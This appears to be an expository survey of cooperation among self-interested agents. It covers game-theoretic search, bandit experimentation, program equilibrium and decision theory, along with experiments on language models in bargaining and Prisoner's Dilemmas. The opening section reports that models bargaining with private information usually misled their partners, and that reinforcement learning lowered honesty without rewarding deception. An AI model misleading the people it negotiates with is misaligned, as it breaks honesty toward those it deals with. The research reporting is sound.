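Private information gives a selfish bargainer a reason to mislead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether language models do this and whether they benefit from it. Copies of the same model played a buyer and a seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's price limit or only the range it fell in. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with 80 trials per model in each condition.

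The agents made a deal at least 97.5% of the time. The buyer's lowest possible limit was above the seller's highest possible limit, so a price between the two was always acceptable to both. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (openness even against their own interest). When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 across the five models, which indicates that it usually misled without quite lying. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, slightly more trusting than neutral.

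Even so, the uninformed side got the better deal. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the available gain as the buyer and 29% as the seller. The same thing happened with every model and in both roles, although standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will usually do better. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with an offer that the other could not have accepted without a loss, compared with 5–7% of trials when both sides were informed. The informed agent then conceded more than it did when both were informed. In effect, not knowing the other side's limit worked like a commitment to a tough position. Too much honesty does not explain the informed agents' worse results, since they misled their partners.

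Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain, and rewarded it only for its own gain. A trained buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and a trained seller by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by as much as 0.72 for sellers, although nothing in the reward encouraged deception. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

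The advantage did not hold when both sides had the same training. When only one side knew the other's limit, two copies of the jointly trained model made fewer deals than two untrained copies, and their combined gain was lower by up to 14% of the total available.

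## Searching together and sharing what is found

An agent that shares an answer can still use it, whereas a business agent that hands over a contract no longer has it. Mohamed and Huhns base their second case on this difference. They imagine a query agent that visits many sites and databases to answer its user's question, then freely gives the result to any agent that asks. Agents with similar questions can use that answer instead of visiting all the same sites.

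They also propose a collective store, a large database to which query agents contribute their results. They took the idea from simulations by Parisi, Pedone and Cecconi, in which groups that pooled some of their resources survived severe conditions, while individuals without a store died. Unlike food or money, query results are not used up when one member takes them. The store could also derive new results from those it holds, and agents with fast connections could supply answers to devices with slow ones.

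Sharing an answer takes only the effort of passing it on. But somebody must find the answer first, and sharing it does not reduce the work for the agent that finds it. An agent may therefore be willing to share everything it finds and still search much less than the group needs.

### When to stop looking

Suppose an agent examines options one at a time, incurs a search cost for each, and can go back to the best option it has found. *Joint search with self-interested agents and the failure of cooperation enhancers* (Rochlin, Sarne and Mash, 2014) gives the standard rule. The agent should stop once its best option reaches a reservation value, the value at which the expected improvement from examining one more option equals the search cost.

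Suppose the value of each find is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best find so far is worth r, the next look beats it with probability 1 − r, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − r)/2. The expected improvement from another look is therefore (1 − r)²/2. If each look uses up 0.02 of value, the expected improvement equals that amount at r = 0.80, so a selfish agent stops once it finds something better than 0.80. One look in five does, so the agent takes 5 looks on average.

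Now let a second agent use the same find without searching. Each improvement benefits both agents, so a searcher that gives weight w to the other's payoff values it 1 + w times as much. Its reservation value is

1 − √(2 × search cost / (1 + w)).

At w = 1, the searcher stops at 0.86 after about 7 looks. Its own payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.79, while the other agent's rises from 0.90 to 0.93.

A selfish second agent will not search if it knows that the first is searching. The first agent will find something worth between 0.80 and 1, and a look by the second would improve on that by only 0.007 on average, a third of what the second agent gives up by looking.

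### Joint search

Rochlin and colleagues extend this problem to a group. In their example, two students need to travel to the same conference and can divide the work of checking routes and fares. Each agent can examine one option per period for a limited number of periods (the search horizon). No two agents examine the same option, every agent can use the best find, and its value does not fall when more agents use it. The agents report their finds truthfully, either after each option they examine or only when the search ends. Rochlin and colleagues then compare agents that maximise the group's total payoff with agents that maximise only their own.

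In the simplest case, five agents can take one look each, and finds are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each further searcher adds less than the one before:

| Agents searching | Expected best find | Gain to each agent from the last searcher | Gain to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

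A cooperative group of five agents should add searchers as long as the group's total gain from one more exceeds the search cost. A selfish agent compares the cost with only its own gain. At a cost of 0.1, all five should search, but only two selfish agents will. At a cost of 0.3, three should search (Rochlin and colleagues print two, but their formula gives three), but only one selfish agent will, which lowers the average payoff from 0.57 to 0.44.

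The selfish agents all want the best option and all receive it, so they disagree only about who should search. With 0.3 deducted from its payoff for searching, the third agent would search only if it gave each of the others' payoffs a weight of at least 0.65.

Rochlin and colleagues prove that cooperative agents can only gain, on average, from having more agents in the group. Cooperative agents also benefit from a longer horizon, lower search costs, a better fallback (an option the group already knows about) and reporting finds during the search. The researchers also show that each of these changes can leave selfish agents worse off.

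Their examples mostly use an equilibrium in which every agent searches with some probability between 0 and 1. When three agents each have a search cost of 0.2 and up to ten looks, each expects a payoff of 0.464. If a fourth agent with a cost of 0.45 joins, the original three each expect 0.453 and the newcomer expects only 0.075.

This happens because agents choose at random only if searching and not searching are worth the same to them. A search is worth 0.45 to the newcomer only if the others hardly ever search. In the model, the original three therefore each search about 5% of the time, while the newcomer, for whom searching is most burdensome, searches about 86% of the time.

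The same game has another equilibrium, in which the newcomer never searches and the original three behave as before. They get 0.464 each, and the newcomer gets 0.58. Rochlin and colleagues expect agents to use an equilibrium that is better for everyone when there is one, so this example shows that a group can lose by failing to settle who will search, not that a larger group has to do worse.

Giving two agents more periods to search can do harm in a similar way, because each can use the extra time itself or rely more on its partner to do so. Rochlin and colleagues found that the probability of searching fell much more at a search cost of 0.2 than at 0.16, and that the loss could outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

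### When a good find discourages others

A better fallback also makes each agent less willing to search. Suppose two agents can each search once, and searching reduces the searcher's payoff by 0.2. With no fallback, each searches with probability 90% in the randomised equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 0.45. If they already know of an option worth 0.3, each searches with probability 39% and has an expected payoff of 0.40. If the agents cooperated, the same fallback would raise each agent's expected payoff from 0.47 to 0.48.

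The loss disappears if the selfish agents can agree that only one of them will search. Their average payoff is then 0.40 without the fallback and 0.445 with it.

Reporting a find during the search gives everyone else a fallback, so they may stop searching and leave the reporter worse off, even if sending the message is free. Suppose each look lowers the searcher's payoff by 0.1, and A, in its only look, has found an option worth 0.6. B has one look left. If A reports the find, B's look has a 40% chance of beating it, by 0.2 on average, for an expected gain of 0.08, so a selfish B stops. If A says nothing until the end, B knows only that A has looked once, and expects its own look to add 0.17. B therefore searches, and A gains 0.08 on average at B's expense.

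A's silence leaves B worse off by 0.02, because B then searches, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 and raises it by an expected 0.08. The two agents together gain 0.06, so an impartial A would also keep quiet if it knew that B was selfish. If B gave A's payoff a weight above 1/4, A could report at once and B would still search.

Rochlin and colleagues make reporting compulsory in their model because selfish agents would not choose to report good finds. They suggest that students would comply for fear of losing their reputation. Protecting a reputation is one way that sharing a find can later benefit the agent who shared it.

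Even compulsory reporting has mixed effects. In one example, two agents have two looks each. Each look costs 0.01 and has a half chance of finding something worth 1, and otherwise finds nothing. Continuous reporting raises each agent's expected payoff slightly, from 0.922 to 0.925. But with three agents and finds whose values are evenly spread, Rochlin and colleagues found that continuous reporting lowered payoffs across a wide range of costs, horizons and group sizes. They suggest that Jill and Jack's adviser might do better to seat the students in separate offices until they have finished.

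### Trying an option that may be worthless

So far, an agent could learn what an option is worth by looking at it once. But an agent testing a new method may have to fail many times before it can conclude that the method doesn't work, and every agent that sees the failures learns from them. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) studies this problem, with examples such as health authorities testing a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site.

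Each agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which yields s per unit of time, and a risky one, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If the risky option is good, it produces rewards at random moments, at an average rate of λ, and yields an average of g per unit of time, which is more than s. If it is bad, it never yields anything. All agents see all results, so the first success proves that the option is good. Until then, their shared belief that it is good falls as they try it without success.

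If N agents maximise their joint payoff and discount the future at rate r, they should all keep trying the risky option until their belief falls to

rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs).

The stopping belief of a cooperative group is lower when the group is larger, because more agents benefit from a success. Selfish agents stop where a single agent would, whatever the size of the group. Keller and colleagues prove this for agents who act only on their current belief, both in the equilibrium where all agents behave alike and in the equilibria where each agent chooses one option at a time and switches between options a limited number of times.

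Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, ran an experiment with s = 10, g = 25, r = 1/120 and λ = 1/100, measured in seconds, and a starting belief of 1/2. With these numbers, the formula gives:

| Agents | Stopping belief, cooperative | Stopping belief, selfish | Total seconds of trying, cooperative | Total seconds of trying, selfish | Chance of giving up on a good option, cooperative | Chance of giving up on a good option, selfish |
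|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 119 | 119 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.233 | 163 | 119 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.233 | 193 | 119 | 14% | 30% |

Consider three agents whose belief that the risky option is good has fallen to 0.2. An agent that tries it gives up 10 per second for an expected 5, a net loss of 5. The chance of a breakthrough is worth only 3.6 per second to each agent, so no selfish agent will continue, but it is worth 10.8 to all three together, so the group should. An agent that gave each of the others' payoffs a weight of 1/3 would keep trying alone until its belief fell to 0.18. In general, for N agents and a weight of w, 1 + w(N − 1) replaces N in the formula.

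Free riding begins before the belief falls to the selfish stopping point. With these numbers, at least one of two agents plays safe and watches the other when the belief is between 0.23 and an upper limit of at least 0.34. Keller and colleagues show that the same agent cannot do all the trying in this range, because the free rider would be better off than the agent doing the work and so would have more reason to try the risky option itself. The agents must therefore swap roles at least once. Sharing the work more evenly makes the group learn faster. If the agents keep swapping after smaller and smaller changes in belief, they can do nearly as much trying in total as a cooperative group, but they do it too slowly.

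Selfish agents can avoid some of the delay if they also respond to each other's past choices. Hoelzemann and Klein explain that in the best such equilibrium of this model, everyone tries the risky option until the belief reaches 0.233, but they still stop too early. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019), Hörner, Klein and Rady show that fully efficient equilibria can exist when payoffs follow other random processes.

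The result also depends on a single success proving that the option is good. In *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, Keller and Rady (2009) let a poor option pay out occasionally too, so a success is encouraging but not conclusive. An agent then has a reason to keep trying the option past the point where it would stop alone, because a success may persuade the others to try it too, and the agent will learn from their results.

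Keeping results private might also help. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack find that when results are public, agents stop at the same point as a lone agent would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. They find that private results can ease this problem, which fits Rochlin and colleagues' finding that agents may search more when they do not immediately see what others have found.

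Hoelzemann and Klein tested the theory on 100 people in groups of two or three. In some groups the risky option was the same for all members, and in others each member's option was good or bad independently, so nobody could learn from anyone else. Before a first success, people in pairs tried the risky option 59% of the time when they shared it and 82% of the time when they didn't. For groups of three, the figures were 54% and 84%.

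Some of this gap would exist without free riding, because people who see each other's failures become pessimistic sooner. But participants also tried the risky option significantly less at the beliefs where the theory predicts free riding. They switched options more frequently and more often left one person to experiment alone. Despite the free riding, groups with a common option earned more, because members could use each other's results.

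### Competing for one prize

One way to make selfish agents search is to reward whoever finds the best option. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that all the agents could pay a fee to the one that finds the lowest price. This gives each agent a reason to search, but it also makes them rivals.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, analyse agents that search separately for as long as they like, with a fixed prize for the best find. In equilibrium, each agent stops at the first find good enough that the chance of a single look reaching that standard is

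number of agents × search cost / prize.

With two agents, a search cost of 0.02 and a prize of 1, this chance is 0.04. If finds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each agent searches until it finds something worth at least 0.96. This takes 25 looks on average, compared with 5 for an agent searching for its own use. Each agent spends an average of 0.5 on looking and wins half the time, so its expected payoff is zero. Adding agents makes each one search less, but their total spending always equals the prize.

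If there are prizes for lower places too, the amount of searching depends only on the difference between the average prize and the last prize. This difference also affects whether agents share. Suppose one of two agents has the winning find and could let its rival submit the same one, with a coin toss to decide who comes first:

| Prizes | Each agent stops at | Looks per agent | Expected payoff per agent | Loss from sharing the winning find |
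|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.96 | 25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | No search | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rival gains exactly what the finder loses, so even an impartial agent has no reason to share. Sabotage becomes more attractive as the prizes become more unequal. With prizes of 1 and 0, an agent that is about to lose would give up as much as 1 to spoil its rival's find, but with prizes of 0.6 and 0.4 it would give up only 0.2. Making the prizes equal would remove the reason for sabotage, but also the reason to search.

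An organiser can reduce this conflict by dividing the prize among only the agents that succeed. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests in which nobody initially knows whether the innovation is possible. If the organiser announces every success immediately, giving the whole prize to the first agent to succeed produces the most innovation. But under some conditions the organiser does better to keep successes secret until a deadline and then split the prize equally among all who succeeded. Agents then don't quit because they hear that someone else has succeeded, and an agent that never searches gets nothing. They still have no selfish reason to give each other solutions, because each additional success reduces their own share.

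Rivals may also withhold their failures. According to *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), firms and researchers tend to publish successes, which can raise their reputation, share price or profits, but keep unsuccessful drilling and failed experiments to themselves. Reporting a failure takes little effort and could save others a lot of work, but in a race for one prize, a rival's wasted work improves the agent's chances.

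This secrecy is wasteful when both sides practise it. *Duplicative search* (2016) models two rivals looking for treasure on an island. If they cannot avoid searching the same places, the effort they put into searching is worth as much as the treasure itself. *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020) finds that rivals with private clues about where a prize is hidden may all gain from dividing up the locations, even if they share nothing else. It can therefore be rational for agents to agree on where each will look, even if they would never share a find.

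### The search agent's decision

The search agent must decide whether to publish an answer it already has and how long to look for a better one. If publishing takes no effort and the other users are not rivals, a selfish agent loses nothing by publishing, although some language-model agents withhold information even when they gain nothing from it. If publishing takes a little effort, slight concern for each of a large number of users is enough to make it rational. This no longer holds if the find is something like the last cheap seat on a flight, which the agent could lose by telling others.

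Looking longer is a bigger commitment. Suppose the agent searches for itself and 1,000 users who do no searching, again at a cost of 0.02 per look. Its total weight on the users' payoffs, 1,000 × w, takes the place of w in the formula for the reservation value:

| Weight on each user | Agent stops at | Average looks | Agent's own payoff | Each user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
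| 0.001 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 17 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 50 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 158 | −2.17 | 1.00 |

The first few extra looks take the agent little effort and benefit the users a great deal. An impartial agent goes much further and puts more effort into the search than its own answer could justify. This maximizes social welfare, but an owner who wanted only an answer would not give the users' benefit so much weight. That weight would also fail Mohamed and Huhns's test that helping should not get in the way of the agent's own goal.

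If the users can search too, a selfish agent may not search at all. Even if all 1,001 agents want the same answer and are willing to share it, each will prefer to let another agent search for it. They have good reason for what Castelfranchi calls cooperative goal adoption, but a shared goal does not determine who should search or for how long.

Restricting who can use the collective store can give selfish agents a reason to contribute to it. Mohamed and Huhns suggest giving agents that contribute more a higher priority when they use the store. This rule would have to account for the quality of contributions, or agents could earn priority by contributing many poor results. Rochlin and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which only agents that agree to do a set amount of searching can use what the others find.

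With five agents, one look each and a search cost of 0.3, all five search under this rule, and each gets an expected payoff of 0.53. This is slightly below the cooperative average of 0.57, because two of the looks benefit the group by less than the search cost. It is still above the free-riding average of 0.44, and an agent that refused to join would have to search alone and could expect only 0.2.

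## Agents whose decisions are linked or visible to each other

Suppose A is selfish, plays the helping game once and can expect neither payment nor a later favour. By the reasoning so far, A should refuse to help. But suppose also that B is an exact copy of A, with the same program and the same inputs. If the program doesn't choose at random, A and B must make the same choice, so A gets 2 if it helps and 0 if it refuses.

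Artificial agents can easily be in this position, since many owners choose the same few models. Yet the original argument for refusing still seems to hold, because whatever B does, A gets 1 more by refusing. Philosophers disagree about which argument A should follow, and they have built rival theories of rational choice around cases like this one.

### Three decision theories

In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it causes. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A should treat the chance that B helps as fixed. If that chance is x, A expects 3x − 1 from helping and 3x from refusing. A should therefore refuse, even if B is an exact copy of A.

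Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcome A should expect on learning that it had chosen that act. A's choice is evidence about B's choice. Let p be the probability that B helps if A helps, and q the probability that B helps if A does not. A expects pb − c from helping and qb from refusing, so helping is rational when

b × (p − q) > c.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the evidential agent helps only if p − q exceeds 1/3. The difference is 1 if B is an exact copy, so the agent helps. The difference is 0 if B is an unrelated stranger, or if the agent is certain that B will help in any case, so the agent refuses, as the causal agent does.

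How alike two agents must be depends on how likeness is measured. If B makes the same choice as A with probability a, whichever choice that is, then p = a and q = 1 − a, so a must exceed 2/3. If B instead follows A's reasoning with probability s and otherwise refuses, then p = s and q = 0, so s need only exceed 1/3. A probability of 60% is therefore enough only under the second measure.

The condition is w × b > c, the rule for an agent that cares about others, with p − q in place of w. The two reasons to help can also combine. Suppose p − q and A's weight w are both 0.2, so that neither is enough alone. Helping lowers A's own expected payoff by 0.4 and raises B's by 2.8. A's utility rises by 0.2 × 2.8 − 0.4 = 0.16, so A should help.

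The search agent may have many copies. If 1,000 other users run the same program, and each published answer saves each of them 0.01 units, an agent whose copies all follow its choice gives up 1 unit of effort and gets back 10. Publishing would still be worthwhile if p exceeded q by just over 0.1. The business agent has no such reason to hand over its contract, because its b is no greater than c and p − q cannot exceed 1.

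Causal theorists object that evidential reasoning treats evidence of a good outcome as if it were a cause of that outcome. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test question in which a gene causes both heart attacks and waking late. Getting up early would be evidence of a healthy heart, but it wouldn't make the heart healthier. Causal theorists think an agent makes the same mistake when it helps a copy of itself on evidential grounds.

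One reply is that the gene affects the heart by a route that doesn't pass through the decision, whereas B's choice comes from the same reasoning as A's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built functional decision theory on this distinction. Under this theory, an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. A and its copy run the same procedure, so they get 2 each if it outputs "help" and 0 each if it doesn't, and A should help. The heart doesn't run the procedure, so in the gene case functional decision theory gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

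This seems right for exact copies. It is much less clear what functional decision theory recommends for two models trained on similar data, or for one model given two different prompts. There is no agreed method for working out what a similar agent would do if the agent's own procedure gave a different answer.

Evidential and functional theorists also point out that their agents get 2 each when paired with copies of themselves, while causal agents get 0 each. The causal theorist answers that those agents do better only because they have helpful partners, and that anyone with a helpful partner would do better still by refusing to help. But a causal agent whose partner is always a copy of itself never has a helpful partner.

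The dispute matters less to someone choosing the program before it is copied, because that choice affects what both copies do. A selfish designer who will benefit from both copies' payoffs, or who expects to meet a copy, can justify choosing a program that helps on purely causal grounds.

### From superrationality to common rationality

The argument for helping someone who reasons as you do goes back to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). The paper quotes a version by the game theorist J. V. Howard, who compares two rational players to two good students given the same arithmetic problem. The students will reach the same answer, so each player should expect the other to make the same choice it does, and should therefore cooperate.

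Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality and tested it in 1983 on 20 friends and acquaintances. Each person chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their games with all 19 others. A pair got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. Six people cooperated and fourteen defected. The cooperators got 15 each and the defectors 43, though everyone would have got 57 if all had cooperated. These people were intelligent and faced the same problem, but they did not reach the same answer, and any cooperator who had assumed they would ended up much worse off.

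Designers can give agents the same decision procedure. In their 1984 work behind *Cooperation Without Communication*, Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Rosenschein, then at Stanford, studied agents that cannot communicate but know the payoffs and something about how each other decides. If the game looks the same to both agents and they use the same procedure, they can only reach outcomes in which they act alike, and the best of these in the helping game is mutual help. Ginsberg developed the idea in 1985 as an assumption of common rationality.

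Common rationality works less well when agents should do different things. In the search example with five agents, one look each and a search cost of 0.3, the best plan has three agents searching, for an average payoff of 0.57. Five identical agents cannot pick which three should search. If they all search, each gets 0.53. They do slightly better, at 0.55, if each searches with a probability of about three quarters. To gain the remaining 0.02, they would need some way to tell themselves apart, which could be as simple as a serial number.

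If one agent gives up more by helping than the other does, they no longer face the same problem either, and the students' argument doesn't apply. A shared procedure could still produce a joint plan, but somebody would have to specify how to divide the gains.

### Programs that read each other's code

The causal theorist's objection no longer applies if B can see how A decides and respond to it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called one such situation program equilibrium. Each owner submits a program, each program reads the other's code, and the programs choose whether to help. The pair is in equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different program.

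The simplest example is a program that helps if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. If both owners submit it, each gets 2. An owner who replaces it with anything else gets at most 0, because the other program will refuse, so even an owner who reasons causally has no reason to switch. R. Preston McAfee and Howard both described such a program in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

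CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in one copy's code is enough to make the two copies refuse to cooperate, even though comments don't affect what a program does. If two developers had the same idea but wrote it separately, their programs wouldn't cooperate either.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can support any payoffs the agents could reach by choosing independently, provided each agent gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the helping game, that minimum is 0. So in one equilibrium, A always helps and B helps 40% of the time, which gives A 0.2 and B 2.6. In another, nobody helps. Readable code therefore makes mutual help possible for selfish agents, but their owners still have to coordinate on an equilibrium that includes it.

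Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise when another program would cooperate, even if their code was very different. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will help it. It helps if it finds one and refuses otherwise. Provided its axioms prove only true statements, no program can get FairBot's help while refusing to help it.

Two FairBots help each other rather than waiting for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let S be the statement that both FairBots help. If a proof of S existed, each program would find in it a proof that the other helps, so both would help and S would be true. The programs' axioms are strong enough to prove that S is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, whenever such axioms prove that a statement is true if it is provable, they also prove the statement itself. So a proof of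 S exists, both programs find it, and both help. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots help each other.

An unlimited search for proofs is impractical, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that a version of the program limited to proofs of a fixed maximum length, say a million characters, also cooperates with itself.

FairBot also helps an agent that helps everybody, although it could take that agent's help and give nothing. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect. They joke that, by the same logic, a person with a cold should infect friends in return for the virus not having mutated into something worse. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program refuses to help an agent that never helps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but refuses to help an unconditional helper.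 The added proof has to concern the opponent's treatment of a third party, because Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs of this type, one that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and refuse the unconditional helper.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues do not think their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and possibly on very long computations. Applying them to large neural networks is also difficult, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what such a network will do.

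### Running the other program

An agent that cannot prove what another will do might still be able to run it and see. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that does this in three steps:

1. With a small probability ε, help and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the other agent's program, with this program's code as its input.
3. Do whatever the other program did in that run.

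Suppose A and B both use it with ε = 0.1. A draws a random number that falls outside the 10% range, so it runs B's program. The simulated B also draws a number outside the range, so it runs A's program. This simulated A draws a number inside the range and helps. The simulated B copies it, and the real A copies the simulated B, so A helps. However long the chain gets, it ends when some run helps without simulating the other agent, and every run above it then helps too. The real B goes through its own chain and also helps. Each chain takes nine simulations on average.

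Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Here the earlier rounds are only simulations, so the agents need to meet only once.

If B always refuses, A still helps 10% of the time, so B gets 0.3 on average, compared with 2 for helping. B's owner would gain by submitting a refuser only if 3ε were greater than 2, that is, if ε were above 2/3. This is the evidential condition again. A helps for certain if B helps and with probability ε if B refuses, and the difference, 1 − ε, must be at least 1/3. This time B's behaviour causes A's, so causal and evidential theorists agree.

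A smaller ε reduces A's average loss to a refuser but increases the number of simulations needed when A meets a program of its own kind. At ε = 0.01, the loss averages 0.01 and the number of simulations averages 99. At ε = 0, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

The programs in this section treat various partners as follows:

| Program | Identical copy | Copy with a changed comment | Always helps | Always refuses |
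|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Helps | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| FairBot | Helps | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| PrudentBot | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Oesterheld's program | Helps | Helps | Helps | Refuses, except with probability ε |

The last three also mostly cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld proved in 2022. The exception is a PrudentBot that is too strict. Because a partner may help a refuser by chance, Oesterheld's PrudentBot requires proof only that its partner refuses a refuser with at least a set probability. If that probability is 95% and ε is 0.1, PrudentBot will refuse, because its partner refuses a refuser only 90% of the time.

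The simulation method fails when there is a third agent. Each run now simulates two others, so at ε = 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the number can grow without end. Simulating one partner chosen at random avoids this but can leave the agent unable to tell whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which agent 1 sees agent 2 refuse to cooperate in a simulation. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 is cheating or punishing agent 3 for refusing in a simulation that agent 2 ran.

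Cooper and colleagues fix the program by giving all the agents the same list of random numbers. Each agent uses the list to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It then simulates everyone in those earlier rounds, passing on a shorter list each time, so the process must end. Because the agent sees the whole history, it can tell who refused first. With the shared list, simulation can support any outcome that gives every agent more than its guaranteed minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulating programs cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

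The method also fails if an owner shows one program and runs another, because simulating the displayed code does not show what the hidden code will do. An agent with secret instructions in its prompt poses the same problem, even if everyone knows which model it uses.

### Constrained maximisation

People can often tell something about each other's character, and the philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that this partial knowledge can be enough to make cooperation rational. A straightforward maximiser refuses to cooperate whenever refusing benefits it more. A constrained maximiser helps only partners it expects to help in return, and only if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated.

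Gauthier asked how well constrained maximisers must recognise each other. Suppose they make up a share r of the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser that meets one exploits it with probability q. Otherwise nobody helps. In the usual helping game, a constrained maximiser expects 2rp − (1 − r)q per meeting, and a straightforward one expects 3rq. The constrained one does better if

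p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | p must exceed q by a factor of | Lowest p if q is 10% | Highest q at which constraint can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.56 | 16% | 64% |

Constrained maximisers therefore have to be very good at telling each other from cheats when they are a small minority, but only moderately good when they are most of the population. Even then, the disposition is no longer advantageous if cheats succeed too often.

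In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson turned such dispositions into short computer programs and let them test each other before choosing. His conditional cooperator, which resembles FairBot, helps any agent that will help it. His reciprocal cooperator, which resembles PrudentBot, also checks that its help is necessary to get the other agent's help, so it exploits agents that would have helped anyway. Danielson argued that the reciprocal cooperator is more rational. On his view, rational constraint is less generous than many people would expect morality to be.

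The harsher program may also protect the population. Among conditional cooperators, an agent that helps everyone does as well as the rest, so such agents can become common. An agent that always refuses to help can then easily exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting the unconditional helpers first.

A well-known objection to Gauthier is that an agent gains only by appearing to have the disposition. An agent that passes for a constrained maximiser and then refuses to cooperate gets 3, while a real one gets 2. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty, so pretending is unreliable. Whether that is enough depends on p and q. If half the population is constrained and cheats succeed more than half the time, being constrained brings no advantage, however well agents recognise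 cooperators.

The objection seems more serious for artificial agents whose code is hidden, because their owners can test thousands of versions and keep one that looks cooperative but isn't. Readable code solves this problem only if others can verify that the agent is running it.

Even a sincere constrained maximiser would get more by refusing to help once its partner has recognised it as one. Gauthier held that helping is still rational because it comes from a rational disposition. Derek Parfit disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition to act irrationally. A program that cannot reconsider will help regardless of who is right, but a language model that thinks through its options at the last moment might not.

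### Similarity signals among language models

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models act on information about how alike they are. They gave nine models a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and told each to maximise its own points. Each player got 2 points if both helped and 1 if neither did. If only one helped, the helper got 0 and the other got 3. Helping therefore lowered a player's own score by 1 and raised the other's by 2. Let p be the probability that the other player helps if the model helps, and q the probability that it helps if the model doesn't. Helping raised the model's expected score only if p − q exceeded 1/2.

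Kundu and colleagues also told each model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, meaning that the two reasoned and reached conclusions alike when facing the same strategic problem. They added that the other agent could see this information too. They varied the similarity score from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and collected ten decisions from each model at each level.

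When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the much older GPT-4o refused almost every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always refused at a similarity score of 0% and always helped at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini refused at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation then fell back to zero. GPT-4o sometimes helped and sometimes refused throughout.

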